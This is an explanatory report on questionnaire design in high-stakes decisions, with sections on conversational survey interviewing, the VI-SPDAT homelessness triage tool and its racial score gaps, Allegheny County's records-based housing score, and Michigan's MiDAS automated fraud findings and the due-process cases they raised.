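The agencies could have prevented some misunderstandings by writing better questions. In the telephone study, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses concerned people's own transport or do-it-yourself moves, and Conrad and Schober estimate that a few extra words would have prevented them. But the misunderstandings about household furniture involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition. Covering all of these in the question would cause the same trouble as a housing form with a line for every unusual household.

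#### Cost

Explanation takes time. In the telephone study, conversational interviews took a median of 9 minutes, compared with 5 for standardized ones. In the transcribed subsample, 76% of the explanations changed nothing. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (*Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, 2018) coded 111 face-to-face interviews from Germany and likewise found that interviewers explained things to people who had shown no sign of confusion.

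Some of the extra time that conversational interviewing takes is avoidable. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested interviewers on how well they could read emotion and intention in a muffled voice. High scorers took a median of 2.99 minutes to ask 10 questions conversationally and low scorers took 3.49, but about the same share of answers changed in both groups. Low scorers more often gave a definition right after the question, without waiting for a reaction. Their respondents changed 24% of their answers after one of these early definitions and 35% after a definition that followed some sign of difficulty.

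So it is more efficient to wait for a sign of confusion, but an interviewer who always waits will miss people who are confidently wrong, like the respondent who said "five" the second time. How much unnecessary explanation to accept depends on how much harm an error would do. A survey organisation spends four extra minutes on each of thousands of interviews to get a somewhat better average, whereas four minutes is a small burden for a family that might otherwise lose its housing allowance.

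#### Interviewers who mislead

Fowler and Mangione feared that interviewers who were free to explain would give wrong explanations. In the 1997 study, Conrad and Schober found that when conversational interviewers gave information, some of it was inaccurate in 7% of cases. The person went on to answer incorrectly in fewer than half of those cases. In the telephone study, interviewers gave accurate definitions for 116 of 121 questions. Those are good results for people with an hour's training, but the interviewers had only 10 or 12 questions to learn, while a benefits system has hundreds of rules, many of which interact.

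An interviewer can also steer someone without saying anything false. One of the 11 Census Bureau interviewers, working as usual, asked whether anyone in the household had a business. The respondent said Harry had done some gardening since he retired. After several questions about whether he advertised, the interviewer suggested that it wasn't really a business, and the respondent agreed. Schober and colleagues say the interviewer more or less told the respondent what to answer. This may do no harm in a survey if the suggestion fits the survey's definition of a business. But in a decision about Harry's pension, the file would show that his household had denied having a business, when an official had persuaded the respondent to give that answer.

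Different human interviewers tend to make different mistakes. An AI that has learned a rule incorrectly could give the same wrong explanation to every applicant the rule affects, which is worse for the applicants but easier for an auditor to find.

#### Variation between interviewers

The most technical objection concerns interviewer variance, the part of the variation in people's answers that comes from who interviewed them. Suppose each interviewer questions *m* people, and a share *ρ* of the variation in answers comes from the interviewers. The variance of the survey's average is then larger by a factor of

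1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

According to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of household surveys in three countries, *ρ* is usually below 2% in face-to-face surveys. At 2%, with 30 interviews per interviewer, the factor is 1.58, so a survey of 1,800 people is about as precise as one of 1,140 without any interviewer effect. If explanation raised *ρ* much, the loss of precision could cancel out the gain in accuracy.

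West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this in Germany. They sent 60 interviewers to 15 areas, with two in each area trained in conversational interviewing and two in standardized interviewing. Respondents had jobs but had been unemployed at some point, and the researchers could check many of their answers against official employment records, which is a stronger test of accuracy than counting changed answers. Conversational interviewing improved the answers. West (2019), in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups*, reports that it significantly increased interviewer variance on only five of 55 items, and that better accuracy more than made up for the increase. He also shows that errors in answers about people's longest period of steady work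 in the past 20 years varied substantially between conversational interviewers, and says some of them may have applied the technique unevenly.

For a survey, this is a good reply to the objection, because a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a little extra variation. The reply is weaker when each answer decides a case and only one of two babysitters in the same position is told the rule. But standardized wording doesn't protect the other babysitter either. If she misreads the question, the agency treats the two differently, even though its records show that it treated them alike.

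### How far the results carry over to decisions

The results may apply outside surveys. *Survey Interviews as Talk in Interaction*, a response to Suchman and Jordan, observes that talk aimed at filling in a form is common in bureaucratic encounters and medical history-taking. Researchers have begun to build AI versions of the technique, as in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025). But the experiments had three features that many consequential decisions lack.

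The questions in these experiments were mostly factual and not sensitive, and Conrad and Schober explicitly decline to extend their results to opinions or to subjects such as drug use. Hubbard and colleagues later included opinion questions. In their 490 interviews, the share of changed answers to opinion questions rose from 19.7% to 27.8% when the interviewer could explain, while for factual questions it rose only from 6.8% to 9.0%. The changes in opinion answers are harder to interpret than those in the telephone study, because there is no official record to check an opinion against. One definition told people that "extremely risky" meant causing an accident every time. Few people would have assumed that, so some may well have picked a different answer after hearing it.

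The interviewer may matter much more on sensitive questions. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study from Zambia with 16 carefully trained interviewers, differences between interviewers accounted for about one-sixth of the variation in answers overall, and almost a third for questions about psychological ill-health and violence. None of the Schober and Conrad experiments shows whether letting interviewers explain questions would increase or reduce these differences.

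The respondents also had nothing at stake in the experiments. The one with the sister at college had no reason to prefer four to five. A housing applicant who hears the three-month rule could tailor an answer to it, but keeping the rule secret is a poor remedy, because applicants with a good adviser will already know it. The interviewer should probably ask for the facts before explaining the rule: who sleeps in the home, since when, and whether they have somewhere else to live. The interviewer could then work out who counts and tell the applicant why. An applicant can still lie about a date, but an agency can check a date more easily than it can check what someone took "household" to mean. The applicant also doesn't have to notice that a definition matters. The experiments did not compare this order with explaining the rule first, so the idea that it would reduce tailoring is still a guess.

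Finally, official definitions existed for almost everything the interviewers had to explain, and in the laboratory the researchers made sure that these definitions settled every case. Many decisions depend on words that no list of inclusions and exclusions can settle, such as whether a job offer was "suitable" or a fear "well-founded". An AI that confidently explains what such a word means is making policy. The same is true when a definition exists but doesn't cover the case. If an agency's rules don't cover lodgers who are also unpaid carers, no interviewer can tell an applicant whether to count hers. The interviewer can record the arrangement in the applicant's own words and leave the decision to somebody with the authority to interpret the rules.

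## A scored questionnaire for allocating housing: the VI-SPDAT

Recording people's circumstances in their own words takes time, and so does reading the result. Many US agencies that house homeless people have instead used a short list of questions, nearly all with yes/no answers. An outreach worker adds up the points from the answers, and the total helps determine who gets priority for housing. The most common list is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Scoring it takes no AI, but some of its replacements use machine learning.

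Agencies have to rank people for housing because there is far too little of it. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), more than 2,000 eligible households in the Pittsburgh area were assessed in 2019, while about 800 units became available. Moses and Oliva (2022) recall in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* that, without a scored questionnaire, caseworkers had often decided as they saw fit, so a person's chances could depend on which caseworker they got.

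In 2012, a federal rule required local homelessness agencies to run a central intake system, but the government didn't prescribe a questionnaire. OrgCode, a consultancy, and Community Solutions, a non-profit, released the VI-SPDAT the next year. It was free and required no training, and by 2015 agencies in at least 39 states were using it. *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat* (Fackler and Cronley, 2025) puts the total at over 1,000 communities. OrgCode gave a similar figure in 2015, but that figure was for the SPDAT, the longer questionnaire that the VI-SPDAT draws on, and it included Canada and Australia as well as the United States.

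### How one answer changes a score

The form for single adults, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), has a maximum score of 17. For people who score 8 or more, it recommends an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term subsidy with support services. For a score of 4 to 7, it recommends an assessment for rapid rehousing, which offers a short-term subsidy. For anyone below 4, it recommends "no housing intervention".

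In an invented case, a 45-year-old man uses heroin. Nobody has ever thrown him out over drugs, so he can truthfully say no to the first of the form's two questions on drinking and drug use. The second asks whether drinking or drug use will make it difficult for him to stay housed or afford his housing, and he falsely says no.

| Subject | His situation | Points if he tells the truth | Points if he denies the drug problem |
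|---|---|---|---|
| Where he sleeps | Outdoors | 1 | 1 |
| Time without a home | Two years | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency services, past six months | Four emergency room visits | 1 | 1 |
| Money | No income | 1 | 1 |
| Fulfilling activities | None | 1 | 1 |
| Physical health | Chronic lung disease | 1 | 1 |
| Mental health | Would need help to live alone | 1 | 1 |
| Drinking or drug use | Heroin would make rent hard to afford | 1 | 0 |
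| All three health problems together | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 7 |

One false answer lowers his score by two points, because he loses the point for that question and the extra point the form gives people who have physical, mental and drug problems at once. That moves him from the top band to the middle one. Refusing to answer would have had the same effect, since only a yes earns the point. Hiding other things may not change the score. For example, the question about selling sex shares its point with a question about being forced or tricked into things, so a yes to either is enough.

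The band matters a great deal. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) analysed 57,767 records from Utah and found that people who got no housing help returned to a shelter after a median of 28 days. The median was 841 days with rapid rehousing and 1,522 days with permanent supportive housing. Agencies did not assign this help at random, so the housing may not explain the whole difference.

### Why people hold back

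Maurice Clark was living in a tent beside railway tracks in Las Vegas when two outreach workers he had never met came with police officers to question him. He told KFF Health News, for *‘Waiting List to Nowhere’*, that he decided to say no "because there's these officers right there". He did not mention that he had sold sex, had suffered abuse and sometimes thought about suicide, and he held back details of his drug use. He also couldn't remember all of his medical history. He didn't know where the information was going or what it was for, and he didn't get housing afterward.

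Clark had good reasons to keep quiet, but each of these admissions could have moved him up the queue. The soldiers and the disability claimants at least had a fair idea of which answers would hurt them. Earlier programmes that rewarded good behaviour may have taught homeless people to hide the problems that now raised their scores. An assessor quoted in a Minnesota study, *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019), recalled that staff used to tell people, in effect, not to have any problems, but were now asking them to be "super honest".

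To encourage honesty, the sample script in Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) has interviewers tell people that if they are dishonest with the interviewer, they are only being dishonest with themselves. Interviewers also say that people can skip any question, but not that a skipped question earns no points. They could explain that admitting a problem can only raise the score, but then some people would invent problems. They could also let people answer privately on a screen, which tends to make people more candid and would at least keep police officers from overhearing.

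The format makes it hard to correct an inaccurate answer. Interviewers may explain a question, but the manual tells them to ask for yes, no or one word, "not their full story". Even if staff know the person is hiding something, they have to score what the person says. The manual's solution is to follow up with the longer SPDAT, which also uses observation, documents and, with the person's consent, information from other professionals.

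### How well the score predicts

In *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (2018), Brown and colleagues used the records of 1,495 people who had answered the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. They found problems with its reliability (the consistency of its results). The total score did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing people received did. The score may still have identified risk correctly, because if high scorers got the most effective housing, that help may have cancelled out their extra risk. Moses and Oliva cite a study of the youth version in which scores did predict returns to homelessness.

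A team in Los Angeles used county records to test whether the questionnaire's score predicted a broader set of harms, including jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) concluded that the score was little better than a random guess at identifying who would come to harm.

Fackler and Cronley's systematic review of nine studies also found the tool unreliable, with scores only weakly related to people's physical health, mental health and history of trauma. In Utah, Rehn found the longer SPDAT more consistent than the VI-SPDAT. Scores were more consistent when the same assessor repeated the interview, and reliability fell after six months. An old score may therefore be wrong if the person's life has changed, even if they answered honestly.

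### Three explanations of the racial gap

Wilkey and colleagues compared scores by race from 2014 to 2018 in four areas, including Seattle and Portland. Among single adults in the three areas that used the standard form, 34.9% of white people and 31.0% of people of colour scored 8 or more. The report gives an odds ratio of 0.76, which means that people of colour had 24% lower odds of a high score, but it misreads this as their being 32% less likely to get one. There was no significant gap among families.

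Courtney Cronley studied more than 1,300 adults in a south-eastern US city. White women had the highest VI-SPDAT scores, followed by white men, Black women and Black men. Cronley's Homeless Hub summary, *Racial and Gender Bias in the VI-SPDAT* (2021), also lists being Black as a predictor of higher scores, which is hard to reconcile with that order.

The groups may score differently because their needs differ. Marc Dones, a policy director at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that Black homeless people tend to be poorer but less ill than white homeless people. If so, the lower scores measure illness correctly, and the dispute is over whether illness should decide who gets a home.

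Data on later outcomes suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The Los Angeles team found that Black and Latinx clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to come to harm. In Utah, people of colour scored lower but had one of the highest rates of return to shelter when they got no housing. Still, some of these measures are poor evidence of need. Jail bookings, for example, depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

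Another explanation is that people of colour disclose less. In Wilkey and colleagues' data, white single adults were more likely to report problems in eight of the 16 scored areas, including drug use, legal trouble and exploitation. People of colour were more likely to report problems in three: sleeping outdoors, having no fulfilling activities, and being unable to manage basic needs such as washing. Admitting to the last of these is embarrassing but unlikely to attract police attention. One would expect this pattern if many people reason as Clark did, although real differences in drug use and illness could also produce much of it.

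The third explanation is that an honest answer to the same question can mean different things in different groups. The form gives a point to people who aren't taking medicine that a doctor told them to take, so anyone who hasn't seen a doctor can't get that point. Four emergency room visits may show that someone is very ill, or only that they are willing to go to hospital. Cronley found that white women reported more emergency room visits than Black women, and suspects that Black women's scores are reduced both by lower use of health care and by reluctance to report illicit behaviour.

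Total scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Rehn tested for differential item functioning, which means checking whether people who are equally vulnerable overall score differently on a particular question depending on their race, age or another characteristic. But such tests usually estimate overall vulnerability from the same questionnaire. If Black people hold back on every sensitive question, their totals fall too, and the test then compares them with white people who actually have fewer problems. The test also can't show whether people withheld an answer or the question fit their lives poorly.

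Cognitive interviews could show how different groups understand the questions. Researchers could measure withholding by comparing people's reports of recent nights in jail with jail records for the same months, or by randomly assigning people to private or public interviews.

### The developer's defence

In December 2020, OrgCode announced in *The Time Seems Right* that it would begin to phase out the VI-SPDAT. A month later, it told critics that it had designed the tool for triage, to sort people quickly before a fuller assessment, and had meant the score to be one piece of information among several. It said many communities had relied on the score alone and ignored advice about who should ask the questions and when, and it regretted not having insisted on training. OrgCode agreed that it had not designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind, but said advisers had warned that using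 race or gender as criteria would break fair housing law.

Some of this is fair, since nobody designing a triage interview would plan for police officers to be present. But the 2014 manual allowed communities to refer people to housing on the score alone, though it called this less precise. The 2015 form says no special training is required. Careful follow-up also doesn't help people whose low score keeps them from a fuller assessment. Rehn found similar gaps between groups in the longer SPDAT, so misuse of the short form cannot explain all of the gaps.

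Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, had already told its assessors in March 2020 to stop using the VI-SPDAT, citing racial inequity and unnecessary trauma. But KFF Health News later reported an estimate that two-thirds of homelessness agencies still used it. Under San Diego's guidance, *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025), outreach workers should build trust first and use the tool as the last step of a longer triage process.

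### New questions and new weights

The Los Angeles team cut the questionnaire from 35 questions to 19, and a board that included people who had been homeless reworded most of them. Interviewers are supposed to wait until after the first meeting to use it, find a private place, offer the person a different interviewer and suggest a break after difficult questions. The team also used past answers and county records to change the weights. By the team's measures, the new weights raised accuracy by 11% and cut bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latinx clients.

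Changing the weights can correct a group's average score, but it can't recover what one person left out, and it can make that person lose more points for leaving it out. According to KFF Health News, Los Angeles planned to give five points instead of one for having been in jail or police detention, to account for the heavier policing of Black people. Someone as wary as Clark could then lose five points by denying it. The team expects the new wording to make people more forthcoming, but its pilot, with 49 clients and 18 case managers, measured only their comfort with the questions and not the truth of the answers.

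On one question used in Austin, Texas, homeless people get a point for having lived in a neighbourhood that has since gentrified. They have little reason to hide this, and an agency could check it.

### Records instead of questions

Allegheny County went further and stopped asking most people these questions. Since August 2020, its Allegheny Housing Assessment has used machine learning to calculate a score from 1 to 10 from county records, such as those for health care, jail, child welfare and earlier homelessness. The current version predicts the risk of four events in the next year if the person remains homeless: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, at least four emergency room visits, and another episode of homelessness. Most people no longer have to describe their drug use to a stranger or sit through an interview that former clients said took 45 minutes, although the form lists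 it as taking fewer than seven.

The change did not close the racial gap in who got help. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found that more Black clients got places after the switch, but more white clients did too. The researchers found no evidence of a racial gap among people whom the county assessed only from records. The gap appeared among people who also answered a backup questionnaire, made up of the old questions that best predicted harm.

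Staff must use the backup questionnaire when someone has too short a history in the county's data, has recently moved there or is fleeing domestic violence. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to answer it, mainly because the county had thinner records on them, and those who did were more likely than Black clients to get a place. Differences in veteran status, disability and long-term homelessness explain at least part of the gap in placements. The county uses whichever of the two scores is higher, so answering the questions can only help, but people with the longest official histories get that chance least often.

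Records also reflect earlier disclosures. A psychiatric stay appears only if someone got treatment, which may have depended on what they were willing to tell a doctor. The original model counted hospital and emergency visits only if Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had paid for them, so a person without Medicaid could look healthier than they were. The check for whether someone has enough data is also crude. In the version that Cheng and colleagues studied, a person passed if they had had an identity number in the county's system for at least 90 days, even if their record was incomplete.

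People who answer a questionnaire at least know what the agency is asking, while people whom the county scores from records may never learn that a hospital visit is missing, and they cannot opt out if the county has enough data. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that clients worried about wrong or incomplete records, and that it monitors the data for errors. Staff can also discuss a case if the score doesn't fit what the person has told them, but that depends on the person happening to mention the relevant facts. The county still asks everyone directly about domestic violence, which the model does not predict.

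Using records therefore avoids some painful questions, but the people best placed to notice missing information can't see that it is missing. An AI with access to the records could show people which events it had counted and ask what was missing or wrong. Clark would not have to volunteer that he had been in jail, and he could add a hospital visit in another state. He would still have to decide whether to mention the abuse, and preferably he would be asked about it where police officers couldn't hear.

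## The right to answer before benefits are stopped: Michigan's fraud questionnaires

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent people a questionnaire when its records didn't match, whereas Allegheny County scored most people from its records without asking them anything. But if no answer came within 10 or 14 days, the Michigan agency recorded that the person had committed fraud. It did this from October 2013 to August 2015, using a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). MiDAS followed "logic trees", which are fixed if-then rules, and was far simpler than current AI. The agency's mistakes were in what it asked, how it delivered the questions and how it interpreted silence, and a more capable system could repeat all of them.

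### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Khadija Cole received unemployment benefits from March to June 2014 and chose to get the agency's messages electronically. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the agency later noticed a discrepancy between her claim and her recorded earnings. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS issued a questionnaire about unreported wages. The agency posted it to her online account and, according to its records, emailed her to look there. People had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper.

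Cole didn't reply. On 26 February, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud, and her case went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. The agency decided that she had earned $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June, and that it had overpaid her by $362 a week. The overpayment came to $4,706 over 13 weeks, and the agency added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

Cole's lawyers saw the identical weekly figures as a sign of "income spreading". Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The agency's formula divided the quarterly total evenly among the weeks. Suppose a man earns $9,100 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and truthfully reports no income for the other seven. The formula assigns him $700 of income in each of the 13 weeks, so he appears to have hidden $700 a week while on benefits.

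Cole says she never saw an email or a questionnaire and first heard of the debt from a bill in the summer of 2016. The agency's records show that someone often logged into her account before and after the questionnaires. In 2017, while bankrupt, she signed an agreement admitting fraud and a debt of $21,569.83, which the state would treat as paid in full if she paid $7,523.83. That admission is weak evidence that she lied, because many people with little money would sign such an agreement whether or not they had lied. A paper published alongside Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, counted 586 closed cases in which the agency had pursued bankrupt claimants for fraud. In 403 of them the claimant settled, usually for the overpayment plus a much smaller penalty.

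Grant Bauserman did answer, but late. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) records that he collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. His sworn complaint, reprinted in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021), gives his account of the rest. At the end of March 2014, his former employer paid him a bonus for work he had done before losing his job. The agency treated the bonus as wages spread evenly over the weeks from January to March. In October it posted a request for information to his online account, which he had stopped checking when he found new work. He saw the request in late November and faxed a reply on 1 December. Two days later, the agency found that he had misled it and billed him for $19,910.

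In his first letter, he wrote that he had earned nothing from the employer in those months and that the employer must have made a mistake. He didn't mention the bonus in that letter, and explained it only in his third, in March 2015. If the agency had asked whether the employer had paid him anything that spring, and what for, he could probably have cleared this up in one sentence. He says nobody replied to his letters. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund, and in September it concluded that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing. It later returned the money.

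### A form with no safe answer

An earlier ruling in Cole's lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives an example of the questions. The form asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had intentionally provided false information "to obtain benefits you were not entitled to receive". The question is leading because it contains the accusation. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it could come from someone whose information was correct or from someone who had made an honest mistake. The agency needed to tell these two people apart, because only the second had to pay anything back.

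Denying that they had intentionally given false information didn't protect people either, because under the logic trees certain multiple-choice answers always led to a finding of intentional fraud. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), one answer that could lead to an accusation was "I needed the money", which most people who claim unemployment benefits could truthfully choose. A form like this could lead to a false finding of fraud against anyone, but the risk is especially high for people prone to acquiescence or suggestibility.

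The form had room for a statement and evidence, but MiDAS could not judge from them whether someone had meant to deceive. In one case, Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires within two days in September 2012, before MiDAS was in use. In December 2014, a staff member entered his handwritten answers into MiDAS. About four hours later, it had closed the cases with findings of fraud, which the agency eventually reversed.

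The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested cutting answers on the older form that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one about whether the overpayment was a mistake. They also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But some of their advice would have helped claimants. They proposed a title that made clear the form was about fraud, and text explaining that the employer had supplied information and how much money was at stake. An examiner would also have reviewed each decision the system recommended.

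The agency left out the clarifications and dropped the old form's warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud. On the new form, it warned only that it would decide on "available information", without saying what that information was. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud, to no effect.

Officials argued in court that the forms must have been adequate because every plaintiff had testified that nothing about them was confusing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in a second *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* ruling (2021). It held that the plaintiffs had understood the words but couldn't learn from them why the agency suspected them. Cognitive interviews that checked only whether people understood the questions could have missed this. A tester would also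 have needed to give people realistic case histories, like Bauserman's bonus, and check whether their answers included the decisive fact.

### How often the agency was wrong

The best-known figure is that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it when the state had checked only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The Associated Press (2017) put the number checked at 22,427. The plaintiffs in Cole's lawsuit relied on the figure, but they had taken it from news articles and never obtained the auditor's report they cited for it. The agency came to accept the figure, and its director, Dale (2023), wrote of "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings".

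*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives a later and fuller count. It covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, an investigator had become involved after the computer opened the case, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

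In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had therefore often found a real problem with a claim but mistaken its cause for fraud. A person who had made a mistake owed only the overpayment, while a person who had lied could owe five times as much. Other reversals came from the agency's averaging of quarterly wages. Its interim report on cases with some staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), linked 72% of the reversals to this practice.

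Staff still got 44% wrong, partly because they could apply the same logic trees as the computer. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside nearly every step. One of them opened an investigation in October 2014, and the agency mailed a questionnaire to her address in Flint. Two weeks later it ruled her ineligible. The post office returned that notice as undeliverable in November. In late December, Davison called about her online account and gave her new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire or asked her the questions during the call. Under the rule, she still counted as having refused to answer, and in January the agency found that she had committed fraud. She says she learned of the finding when the tax authorities took her refund. She won a late appeal in 2017.

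In 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review its past findings. It was already re-examining about 50,000 cases when it announced the deal in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), and it later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of its constitution. InsuranceNewsNet's *$20M settlement reached in UIA fraud class action* (2022) reported a settlement three months later.

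### Two ways of being heard

The US Constitution bars states from taking someone's property without "due process of law", which normally means telling the person what is happening and giving them a chance to respond. Two Supreme Court decisions address what kind of chance to respond the government must give when it stops paying a benefit.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare payments in New York City, where recipients could object in writing before the city cut them off but could not appear in person before the official who decided. The Supreme Court held that recipients must be able to state their case orally before their payments stop, because an eligible person who lost welfare by mistake could be left without food or a home while waiting for an appeal. It considered written submissions unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not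 get professional help.

The Court also pointed out that a speaker can adapt their argument to whatever seems to matter to the official. Bauserman couldn't do this by fax. If he had been talking to someone who said "but they paid you in March", he would presumably have mentioned the bonus. Schober and Conrad found much the same advantage in conversational interviewing, though the Court was concerned with arguments as well as facts. The Court required only an informal hearing, nothing like a full trial.

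In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), by contrast, the Court held that George Eldridge had no right to an oral hearing before his disability benefits stopped, since he could have one afterwards and would receive back pay if he won. Officials had sent him a questionnaire about his condition. He replied that it had not improved and listed the people who had treated him. After getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, officials wrote that they had tentatively decided his disability had ended, gave their reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed part of their description of his health but sent no more evidence, and the payments stopped.

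The judges gave two main reasons for treating Eldridge differently from the New Yorkers. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the judges expected a wrongful cut to do less damage. Decisions about disability also rested largely on medical evidence, which a doctor could explain better in writing than a patient could aloud. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The second reason has weaknesses too, because many disability claims depend on pain or on how often a person has bad days, and a medical report may include little about either.

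Still, the Court accepted a particular kind of questionnaire, with safeguards that Michigan's lacked.

| | Eldridge's questionnaire | Michigan's fraud questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | His condition and treatment | Included whether the person had lied on purpose |
| Other evidence | Reports from his doctor and a consultant | Employers' reports, with wages sometimes averaged |
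| Reasons for suspicion | Sent to him with a tentative decision | Missing from the form |
| Chance to reply to those reasons | Before payments stopped | On appeal, after the finding of fraud |

### The three factors, applied to Michigan

*Mathews* is best known for its test of how much process the Constitution requires. Courts weigh the private interest at stake; the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

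On the private interest, the district court stressed that unemployed people often have what *Goldberg* called a "brutal need" for benefits. The federal appeals court took a different view in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). The agency had accused the four remaining plaintiffs after their benefits ended, so none of them lost payments they were still receiving. Their losses came later, when the agency took tax refunds or wages or refused a new claim. That makes *Goldberg* a less exact precedent. The sums were still large for people who had recently been out of work. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

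The risk of error is easier to judge because the state measured it. Its review overturned 85% of computer-only findings, so almost any safeguard that brought out the facts would have been very valuable. The *Mathews* judges had far less certain figures. Depending on how one counted, reviewers had overturned either 58.6% of certain appealed disability decisions or 3.3% of all decisions. Appeals give a distorted picture because people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal. The same caution applies to a state audit, cited in the papers published with Gerdes, which found that judges upheld only 8% of the Michigan fraud findings that were appealed. The state's later review is better evidence because it covered people who had not appealed.

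On the government's interest, the district court reasoned that Michigan gained little or nothing by hiding its grounds for suspicion and could cheaply add a basic reason to a pre-written form. Other safeguards would have cost more. MiDAS could not read written explanations, so staff would have had to read tens of thousands of them. A current language model could sort them by content and pass the unclear ones to staff, so an agency now has less excuse for offering only yes-or-no answers.

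The district court concluded that the questionnaire gave inadequate notice. The appeals court did not decide that point. It ruled that the two supervisors still in the case could not be sued, because no earlier decision had clearly established that forms and appeals like these were unlawful. The courts disagreed about when the loss occurs. After finding fraud, the agency sent notices explaining why it believed it had overpaid someone. The district court thought this explanation came too late, because the agency had already made its finding. The appeals court thought it came in time, because people had 30 days to object before the finding became final, and several levels of appeal after that.

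In practice, the appeal was a weak backup because the agency sent the notice through the same channel as the questionnaire, so a person who had missed one was likely to miss the other. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in Bauserman's case, no longer used his online account and missed the agency's messages there. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, about nine months after the finding against him. The agency first refused his appeal because it was late, but eventually decided in his favour.

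### What silence can show

The agency had good reason to impose some consequence on claimants who didn't answer its questionnaires, since otherwise anyone with an overpayment to hide would ignore them. Claimants had also accepted some responsibility. Davison had certified that she knew she had to read the handbook, which told her to report a change of address. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and had not read letters in her account, because she was no longer seeking benefits.

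But silence is good evidence of fraud only if guilty people are much more likely to be silent than innocent ones. Suppose the computer flags 100 people's claims, and 15 of those people lied. If 80% of the liars don't reply, 12 liars are silent. If 60% of the other 85 don't reply, perhaps because they have moved or stopped checking an old account, 51 innocent people are silent. Only 12 of the 63 silent people, or 19%, are liars, hardly more than the 15% in the whole group. These numbers are invented, but the agency often sent its questions months after people had any reason to look for them, which would make silence common among the innocent.

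Silence is even weaker evidence about intent than about eligibility. If a reliable payslip shows that someone worked in a week when they claimed to be unemployed, the agency can reasonably decide that it overpaid them, provided that it reopens the case if they later offer an explanation. To find fraud, it would still need some evidence that they had lied. It could also try to reach them another way before deciding. In Cahoo's case, more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud, so a second attempt need not have delayed the decision.

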